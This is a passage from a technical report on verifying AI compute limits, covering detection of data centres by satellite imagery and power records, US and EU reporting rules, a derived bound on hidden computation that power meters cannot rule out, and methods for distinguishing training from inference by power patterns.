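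That is a very loose limit. If the million chips were all H100s in one place, they would draw about 1.3 GW and could perform the base case's 10^26 FLOP in three days. A facility of that size would be hard to overlook. But the same chips could be split among a hundred sites of 13 MW each, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. An analyst may also know where a data centre is but not which company uses it, because developers often rent computing under secret contracts.

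### Why detection gets harder below 10 MW

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared how detectable facilities of three sizes would be, asking what equipment would be visible and how many other sites would look the same. The table's last column is a separate calculation of how much training each facility could do in a year, assuming the base case's 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip.

| Facility | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres above this size worldwide | Other loads like it | FLOP in a year |
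|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (10,000 H100-equivalents) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospital campuses | 1.3×10^26 |
| 1 MW (1,000) | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 1.3×10^25 |
| 100 kW (100) | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of commercial customers in the US alone | 1.3×10^24 |

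A 10 MW facility stands out because its cooling equipment is too big for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Among US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, 43 per cent have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW facility would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on hospitals, hotels and medium-sized offices. At 100 kW, the facility fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings. Detection therefore drops sharply as a facility shrinks below 10 MW, because it loses its most distinctive feature, the cooling towers, and more buildings resemble it.

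The counts of data centres are less certain than the engineering. They come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave the 10 MW range only 70 per cent confidence and thought it was probably too low. Pilz and Heim made no estimate for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten used the counts on either side as limits. Companies have also built many data centres since 2023.

The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres above 10 MW is even thinner. It comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which sorts images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

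Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are invisible. A classifier that recognises half of small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

Clymer's program did well on sites above 10 MW, but FAS doubts that analysts can find even hyperscale sites, which it defines as those of at least 50 to 100 MW. The results differ because recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than finding one in a country, where nearly every picture shows something else. For a search, the 10 MW limit is best understood as the size below which satellite images stop helping much, though searches for larger sites can still fail.

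A detection limit of 10 MW is too high for enforcing some of the proposed rules. The base case needs 42 MW, well above that, but a 1 MW facility could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months. A 100 kW facility could reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban on total training compute, in the same time. The 16 H100s that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored facilities draw only about 20 kW, so anyone enforcing that allowance would have to rely on tracking the chips. More efficient hardware would put more facilities below 10 MW.

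All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think monitors could rule out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### False matches

Above 10 MW, an analyst's main problem is the number of other sites that look like AI data centres. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night and need a lot of cooling. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten give their combined capacity as 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, well within the range of AI data centres, and the largest reach 500 MW. The EIA's preliminary estimate, reported by Utility Dive, was that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of US electricity. The width of that range shows how hard it was even for a government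 agency to tell which loads were mines.

Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, so their power records may resemble a data centre's, but their buildings usually look different. Hospitals and university campuses can use 10 MW too, though their cooling equipment serves a much larger area. Pictures can therefore rule out many of the sites that look suspicious in power records. Likewise, a warehouse with unusual equipment on its roof is less suspicious if its electricity use falls to almost nothing at night. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining pictures with power records.

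Even so, most of the remaining candidates may not be AI facilities. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that draw a steady load above 10 MW, and five of them are undeclared AI facilities. If an analyst using satellite images correctly identifies all five but wrongly flags one in twenty of the others, the list will have about 55 sites, of which about 50 are false positives. Inspectors could visit that many. If the threshold were 1 MW, there would be perhaps tens of thousands of candidates, all with cooling equipment that looks the same, and inspectors would need some other way to shorten the list.

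Even after finding a real data centre, an analyst can overestimate its power by counting nearby equipment that serves something else, such as a substation that supplies a neighbouring factory. FAS lists such unrelated equipment among the main difficulties in reading satellite images.

### On-site generation

Utility records show only the power a site takes from the grid. A facility with its own generators may use far more, and one with no grid connection doesn't appear in those records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such sites to become more common as US policy encourages data centres to supply their own power.

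xAI's Colossus is the best-documented case. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said that it was supplying the site with 150 MW and that xAI had asked for 150 MW more. xAI had not waited for the new connection. It had also installed gas turbines, with permits for 15 temporary ones. But an aerial photograph taken that spring showed 35. FAS calls this a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

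The utility's records included none of the power from the turbines, and the permits covered fewer than half of the turbines. The correct count came from a specially commissioned flight, though FAS says that satellite images could have shown it too. Even a correct count gives only the power that the turbines could produce, and some may have been spares or not running.

404 Media, citing Epoch AI's notes on the site, reports that xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, its next data centre in Memphis, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Anyone who searched only Tennessee's permits would not have found them.

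However, on-site generation also helps the analyst in some ways. Gas turbines have large air intakes and exhaust stacks that are easy to see from above, and they need permits and a supply of fuel. Epoch AI also finds that data centres which start with their own power almost always connect to the grid later, so they still need a substation. xAI's turbines made its site more conspicuous, even though they made its utility records less informative.

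### What operators have to report

Monitors could skip much of this work if operators had to declare how much electricity each site used and what for, but in the United States they mostly don't have to. Maksimov found in mid-2026 that no standard reporting rules applied to data centres. Many large companies publish a single electricity figure for the whole business, so Amazon's figure could combine its data centres with its warehouses and grocery shops. A 2024 study of 13 major operators found that only Google had disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported the electricity use of their data centres separately.

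In March 2026 the EIA launched pilot surveys to collect better data in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and said it would ask each about at least one data centre, including its energy sources, electricity consumption and servers (EIA, 2026). Participation is voluntary, as the EIA's administrator confirmed in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Department of Energy, 2026).

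On 27 November the EIA proposed a national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and that the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The first survey would take place in 2027. The proposal doesn't state whether operators would have to answer. It also doesn't list the questions, so nobody can yet tell whether the answers would distinguish AI from other computing. A yearly electricity total wouldn't be enough to do that, but it might be if operators also reported the number and type of their chips.

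Even with the right questions, the survey would be of limited use for enforcement. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a law that protects confidential statistics and generally forbids agencies to use the data for anything else. The EIA therefore couldn't give a regulator a list of suspicious sites. The agency also has reason to be careful. In 2024 it started an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, and an industry group sued, partly over some questions about proprietary information. The EIA withdrew the survey and, as Utility Dive reports, agreed to destroy any data it had collected.

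Grid regulators worry instead that large computing loads may suddenly disconnect and destabilise the network. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, the body responsible for North American grid reliability, to write standards for these loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). As drafted in October, they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW with a high-voltage connection (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), FERC has also approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, and a bill of 1 December would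 have the EIA add computing sites to one of its existing forms.

A public register of that kind would make a search much easier, but the grid rules would mostly cover sites that analysts can already find, because satellite images work fairly well for facilities a fifth of the 50 MW threshold. The rules also wouldn't separate AI from cryptocurrency, since NERC's draft puts both in the same category (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed classifying a load above 50 MW as "computational" if at least 25 MW of it comes from IT equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). That would distinguish a data centre from a smelter, but it wouldn't show whether the data centre runs AI.

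The European Union requires more reporting. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power have had to report to an EU database every year since 2024. They give each site's installed IT power, total energy use and the share used by IT equipment, among other figures. The requirement covers sites far too small to pick out in satellite images. But the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the European Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators also don't have to report AI chips separately from other servers.

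The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how much computation they used for training and the actual or estimated energy it consumed, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation covers models, not the buildings listed in the database, so an official who wanted to know how much of a site's electricity went into training would first have to find out which models the developer trained there.

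## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Suppose inspectors have found a site, know which chips it contains, trust the meter on its power supply, and have confirmed that the work the operator declared really ran. They still need to know whether the same chips did anything else. Every operation takes energy, but other work is hard to detect by subtracting the energy of the declared work from the total, because an operation can take very different amounts of energy on the same chip, and the operator controls nearly everything that affects the amount.

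### Why energy per operation varies on one chip

Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where P is power, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy that each operation adds. P₀ is the overhead, or the power that the chip would draw without performing any operations. If the overhead is 80 watts and the meter reads 280, then 200 watts are going into computation. That is enough for 2×10^14 operations per second at 1 pJ each, but only 10^14 at 2 pJ each. The reading is the same in both cases.

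The model comes from the physics of switching circuits, which use energy when they change between 0 and 1. Their power is αcV²f, where f is the clock speed, V is the voltage, c is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and α is the fraction of them that switch in each clock cycle. A chip that performs N operations per cycle performs N×f per second. Dividing the power by this rate gives the energy per operation, r = αcV²/N. The clock speed cancels out, leaving r to depend on the number format, the data, how far the data has to travel, and the voltage.

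The number format matters most, because multiplying long numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying short ones. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation in the format that used the most energy (32-bit) took 13.5 times as much as one in the format that used the least (8-bit integers), with the same kind of data and the same use of memory.

Power also depends on the values of the numbers, because a circuit that receives the same bits twice in a row switches little. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied large matrices on an A100. The chip drew about 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. It ran 4 per cent slower on the random matrices, but someone who took power as a measure of work would conclude that it ran 67 per cent faster.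 Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also varied the data while keeping the size of the matrices fixed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), they found changes in power approaching 40 per cent, with almost no change in running time in their main experiments.

Moving data takes energy even when it takes no extra time. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.9 per cent of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on a B200 went into moving data while the chip was busy calculating. Rewriting the program to do the same calculation more efficiently reduced that share to 12.6 per cent and the total energy by 5.5 per cent. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that fetching data from main memory instead of the chip's own cache added only 4 per cent. Matrix multiplication reuses each number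 many times, so the effect could be much larger for other kinds of work.

The effect of voltage is the least certain. Chips need more voltage to run at higher clock speeds, and Liu and colleagues found that the voltage rises steeply near the top of the range. Kimpson and colleagues had no permission to set the clock on the machines they used, so they assumed that voltage can vary by about 10 per cent either way, which would change r by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

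Other experiments show that the effect is real, but they measured total energy, including overhead, so they don't give r directly. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that an A100 used the least energy to process prompts at about 0.9 to 1.0 GHz, and more at higher or lower speeds. In *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025), cutting the clock speed from 2,842 to 180 MHz reduced the energy a language model used to generate each word fragment by 42 per cent on average.

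The variation is much smaller when nobody is trying to exploit it. Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of real programs on a B200 from a single figure for energy per FLOP, with an average error of 5.9 per cent and a maximum of 25 per cent. A more detailed model reduced the average error to 0.7 per cent, but it needed counts of events inside the chip, which inspectors could get only from hardware that the operator controls.

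### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues ask how much hidden computation could run without raising an alarm. Let C_dec be the number of declared operations. The inspectors know only that the average energy per declared operation was between r_lo and r_hi, and that the overhead energy falls within a range of width ΔE₀.

An honest operator could have used as much as r_hi × C_dec plus the highest possible overhead. The inspectors can't raise an alarm below that total without sometimes accusing honest operators. In the worst case for them, the declared work took only r_lo per operation and the overhead was at the bottom of its range. The operator then had this much energy to spare:

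(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀

Let r_cov be the least energy that a hidden (covert) operation can add. Dividing the spare energy by r_cov gives the largest number of hidden operations that it could pay for. To express that number as a fraction of the machine's capacity, divide it by C_max, the most operations that the machine could perform during the inspection period in the declared number format. If h is the fraction of this capacity that the declared work used, C_dec/C_max, the result is the energy limit:

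β_en(h) = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max)

The first term grows with declared work, because every declared operation adds some uncertainty about energy. The second term comes from the overhead and remains even if the operator declares no work.

Hidden work also needs time on the chips. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. Hidden work in a faster number format can fit more operations into that time. Let γ be the chip's peak rate in the hidden format divided by its peak rate in the declared format. The capacity limit is then

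(1 − h)γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is whichever is smaller. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. The operator chooses h, so the inspectors have to assume the value at which the two limits cross. Write s for (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov and b for ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max). Setting sh + b equal to (1 − h)γ gives

h = (γ − b)/(s + γ) and β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

as long as b is less than γ.

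This derivation assumes a perfect meter. A real meter would have random errors, which average out over a long inspection. But watching for longer doesn't reduce β itself, because the operator can keep making the same choices throughout.

### What the A100 experiments found

Kimpson and colleagues found the range of r for declared work by multiplying matrices on one A100 in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ, for 8-bit zeros, to 19.5 pJ, for 32-bit numbers that flipped as many bits as possible at each step. For their main result, they assume the inspectors can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range to 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

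To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip's power 25 times while it was idle. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had started and as much as 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5 per cent meter error in each direction widens the range between these readings to 41.2 watts.

They found the energy per hidden operation by adding increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second test and measuring how much the total energy rose per added operation. This excludes overhead energy that the chip would have used anyway. The extra operations that used the least energy were 8-bit multiplications of zeros, at 0.53 pJ each, and Kimpson and colleagues use the lower end of the statistical margin, 0.51 pJ. An A100's peak rate is 3.12×10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2.

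With these numbers, s is 2.14 and b is 0.26. The limits cross at h = 0.42, where β = 1.16.

In one second at h = 0.42, the declared work is about 131 trillion operations. The inspectors have to allow 2.19 pJ for each, or 287 joules in total, but the work may have used only 144. That difference, plus 41 joules of uncertain overhead, leaves 184 joules that could power hidden computation. At 0.51 pJ per operation, this is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations, which is 1.16 times what the chip can do in a second with 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit rate, the chip could just finish them in the remaining 0.58 seconds.

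A value above 1 therefore means that the number of hidden operations the power reading can't rule out is larger than the number the chip could have performed in the entire period in its declared format. This is possible only because the hidden operations use a faster format. If they also used 16-bit numbers, β would be 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because they don't think anyone could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. But newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Epoch AI thinks most frontier training now uses, so inspectors of an H100 cluster couldn't safely assume that hidden training uses 16 bits.

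The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and perhaps no real program could achieve all three at once. It also uses Nvidia's published peak rates, and the rates that Kimpson and colleagues reached would lower it to 0.91. But they also showed in a test that an A100 can hide work equal to at least 0.41 of its capacity from a power meter. The true worst case for this chip, with its format checked, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

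### Inspection rights that tighten the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far β would fall if the inspectors knew more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| Inspectors have a trusted meter and can check the declared number format | 1.16 |
| They know the clock speed and memory use, and re-run the declared work | 0.34 |
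| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Inspectors can re-run the declared work on their own chips, with the real data, to measure how much energy it should have taken. The range from r_lo to r_hi then shrinks to the difference in energy per operation between their hardware and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which gives a β of 0.34. They repeated their measurements on three more A100s and the results agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, so the assumption is reasonable for chips of the same model. If the inspectors had to use another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

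This improvement depends on knowing the clock speed. Otherwise, the operator may have run the work at a different voltage than the inspectors did, and β goes back up to about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a way the operator can't falsify, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the frequency. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these is ready to use. For now, the right to re-run the work would improve the bound very little.

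Baker and colleagues write that the inspectors would need to do the re-running on a small computing cluster that both sides had physically secured, because the operator would have to let it process confidential code and data. Both sides would also have to be confident that nobody had tampered with its chips.

The other two reductions come from assumptions about the cheater, which no inspection right can guarantee. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, which is useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, using 8-bit integers and real text. In the two configurations they tried, each operation added 2.54 or 3.21 pJ. Using 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the margin for the lower-energy configuration, reduces β to 0.071. This is the largest proportional reduction in the table, and it depends on two configurations of one layer. Kimpson and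 colleagues don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy, and a cheater would have good reason to look for work that takes less.

The last reduction is easier to accept. A chip that works throughout the inspection has programs and data loaded, so its overhead can't be as low as it was before the chip started a program. Excluding the cold readings narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of the final β of 0.059. If the inspectors could measure overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

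### From one chip to a facility

All these measurements come from A100s in one computing cluster. The formula applies to any chip, but the values of r, the overhead and γ will differ for an H100 or a B200. The experiments also didn't vary the voltage. An operator who could adjust it might widen the range for declared work and reduce the energy each hidden operation uses, so even 1.16 may be too low.

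Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter inside the chip. This is fine in a laboratory, but inspectors couldn't trust it at a site where the operator controls the chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the counter's accuracy, so the 5 per cent error comes from the documentation for much older chips. An external meter would have its own errors. It would also measure power-supply losses and perhaps some of the cooling, which would increase the uncertainty about overhead.

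Nobody has worked out the bound for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them, and each chip has its own values of h and β. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, but their readings would include other equipment, whose consumption inspectors would have to estimate and subtract. Putting a sensor on every chip would avoid this, but might require a new component between the chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

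Two related papers examine what kind of work is running, not how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put an external current probe on the supply of one H200, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models the power of entire data centres.

The bound could also be too pessimistic, because it uses only the total energy over the period. Chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and an operator may have committed to a schedule. Kimpson and colleagues expect that inspectors could learn more from the full record of power over time, or by combining power with other measurements. But every value of β here assumes that the hidden work runs on the declared chips. More efficient hidden hardware would reduce r_cov and loosen the bound.

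### Rules that the bound could support

β is a fraction of capacity, so the amount of hidden training it allows grows with the number of chips an operator has. The table gives the largest number of H100s for which power readings could rule out a hidden run of a given size within a year. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the A100 values of β also hold for H100s and for whole facilities, and that each H100 has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s.

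| β | Hidden run of 10^25 FLOP | Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 270 chips | 2,700 chips |
| 0.34 | 930 chips | 9,300 chips |
| 0.059 | 5,400 chips | 54,000 chips |

These limits apply to all of an operator's chips combined, because the operator could divide the hidden work among several sites. They would halve if the operator could spread the run over two years.

With only a meter and a check on the number format, inspectors couldn't enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on anyone with more than a few hundred chips. Even with β at 0.059, an operator with as much capacity as Google's Omaha site, about 199,000 H100-equivalents, could hide almost 4×10^26 FLOP in a year. Power accounting therefore can't enforce any of the proposed thresholds on the largest developers. Under the best conditions, it could enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on operators with up to about 5,000 chips, or 10^26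 FLOP on those with up to about 50,000.

These limits are cautious because they assume the hidden work runs at the chip's peak rate, which real training doesn't reach. If a hidden 16-bit run reached 40 per cent of the peak, the same formula would give a β of about 0.35 instead of 0.66, without any re-running. A regulator might accept that figure for domestic rules, but it would be a risky basis for a treaty with a rival that had good engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

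Rules about how an operator divides its capacity would tolerate more error. For example, a rule might require at least half of a cluster's capacity to be idle or doing declared work. A β of 0.34 would be low enough to enforce that rule, but a β of 1.16 would not.

Any such rule must also specify which operations count. During training, chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, which saves memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5×10^25. Energy use depends on the operations the chips performed, so an honest operator could appear to be hiding a third of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much repetition an agreement allows, though a strict limit would make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the accounting is simpler for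 a site that only serves users.

Baker and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on energy per operation. Inspectors would count the hours each chip was active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken if run efficiently. Power meters would only need to show whether a chip was active. This replaces uncertainty about energy per operation with uncertainty about efficient running time, and an honest operator with slow software might have hours it couldn't explain. Kimpson and colleagues expect checking both time and energy to constrain a cheater more than checking energy alone, but they haven't yet calculated by how much.

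The shutdown check that Scher and Thiergart rate as highly feasible depends on the operator unplugging the chips. If the chips are on and supposedly idle, h is zero but the formula still gives a β of 0.26, because an idle A100's power can vary by tens of watts.

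## Telling training from inference by the pattern of power use

Total energy use is a weak guide to what a chip has been doing, but inspectors may learn more from how its power use rises and falls. In 2025, Harack and colleagues doubted that even detailed power data could identify workloads reliably. Four studies from 2026 had much more success than that would suggest, but three measured single chips or small servers, and the fourth simulated a data centre.

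### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the chip runs the model on some examples (the forward pass), works out how each parameter should change to reduce the errors (the backward pass), and then changes the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass.

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their own share of the examples, then combine their results before any can continue. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains that the communication software enforces this, so every chip waits for the slowest one. All the chips therefore calculate at the same time and wait at the same time, and the site's power use rises and falls with them.

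Newkirk and colleagues found this pattern in measurements of eight servers training a model with 70 billion parameters. The power of all eight dropped at regular intervals, so its graph looked like a square wave. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to build a mathematical model of the cycle. In this model, each cycle lasts about a second. The chips calculate for 55 to 80 per cent of that time and draw about 30 per cent less power for the rest.

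Other sources describe the cycle differently. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's load drops by 80 to 95 per cent every few seconds. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, describe the communication phase as a brief spike in power, which contradicts the measurements by Newkirk and colleagues. Some of these differences are real, because the cycle depends on the model, the chips and the network. But very little public data is available to settle the matter, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out.

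Because the chips' power use rises and falls together, the rhythm is easier to see at a large site. If 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts together, the total swings by 2 MW. If they swing independently, the swings mostly cancel out, and the total typically fluctuates by only 20 kW, which is √10,000, or 100, times one chip's swing. A chip on its own doesn't have to wait for others, and on a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythmic swing from training was only a few watts.

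During inference, power usually fluctuates at many frequencies at once, with no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step. Exceptions include bulk jobs that process one fixed batch of text after another.

### Recognising training on individual chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia GPUs to record nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to the B200, while the chips ran training, inference, and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision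 trees, to decide whether half a minute of readings came from training.

The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it also flagged about 3 per cent of the recordings that weren't of training. Continuous monitoring would cover 2,880 half-minutes a day, so at that rate a chip that never trained anything would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Inspectors could wait for several flags in a row, but a workload that causes one mistake may well cause the same mistake repeatedly.

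Power was only one of the nine readings, so this result doesn't show how well power data would work alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only power data. They clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and measured the changing current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 ordinary recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. Their random forest classified these with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training".

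The optimiser update made training most recognisable. It probably spends most of its time moving parameters in and out of memory, which leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle, so the current dips. Accuracy was still 95 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only about 38,000 readings a second, so detecting the dip doesn't require millions.

The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. Each recording contained a single workload running in a loop, and every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update. In the inference recordings, the models only processed prompts, whereas a real service also generates text.

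Rahman and Tajdari argue that training also has a feature that no operator can remove. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. That is true, but a power reading doesn't show how much text the chip processed. Inspectors could use this difference only if they had a reliable record of the work, and with such a record they could probably check the work more directly.

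### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both programs learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, in which inspectors record permitted work on the operator's own machine and later look for anything that differs from that record.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on windows of current recorded during this work. The forest splits the data at random repeatedly and gives a high score to any window that ends up alone after only a few splits, because such a window is unusual. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of a separate set of permitted windows would score above it. The monitor raised an alarm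 only when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

The recordings from the test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, although an alarm was already on when 47 began. For the others, the median delay before the alarm was three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The H200 was busy for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but the true rate for a busy chip running inference could still be as high as six an hour.

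An alarm means that the work was undeclared, but the work may not be training. The alarm was also on almost continuously when the chip did calculations unrelated to AI. The monitor would suit an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, but its alarms over other work would be a nuisance under one that restricts only training.

The approach also depends on good reference recordings. In one test, the program learned only from recordings of text generation, but Kimpson set the alarm threshold using recordings of idle time as well. Idle time scored so high that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign from its behaviour that it was broken.

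Inspectors can guard against this by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training, while the working one flagged 100 per cent. A monitor with a subtler fault could pass that check and still miss hidden training, which is harder to recognise than ordinary training. References also go out of date. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the text generation from other days.

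### Recognising training in a facility's total power

One meter on a facility's supply would be much easier to install and protect than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the three researchers who derived the hidden-compute bound, examines whether such a meter could detect training's recurring pattern of power use.

The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one using Ko and Zhu's model. One large job takes 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. A program has to tell from five minutes of power readings whether the large job is training or inference.

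The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. A test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second (Hz). The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving frequency. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

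V = (1/N) × [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 Hz. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that frequency's strength to the median strength in the frame. Each step up or down between frames subtracts one point from the score. Training scores high because its rhythm stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, so a path either loses points for the jumps or passes through weaker frequencies.

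With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows, the program detected 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the simulation. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements but couldn't check it against facility data, which companies keep private. They devised the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real power traces. If real inference is more regular than they assume, false alarms will be more common.

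A rhythm also doesn't prove that training is taking place, because bulk inference and other repetitive jobs can trigger the program. An A100's own power controller produces a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which is within the range the program searches. If an agreement allows small training runs, the program would detect those too, but it wouldn't show how large they were.

### How fast the meter has to be

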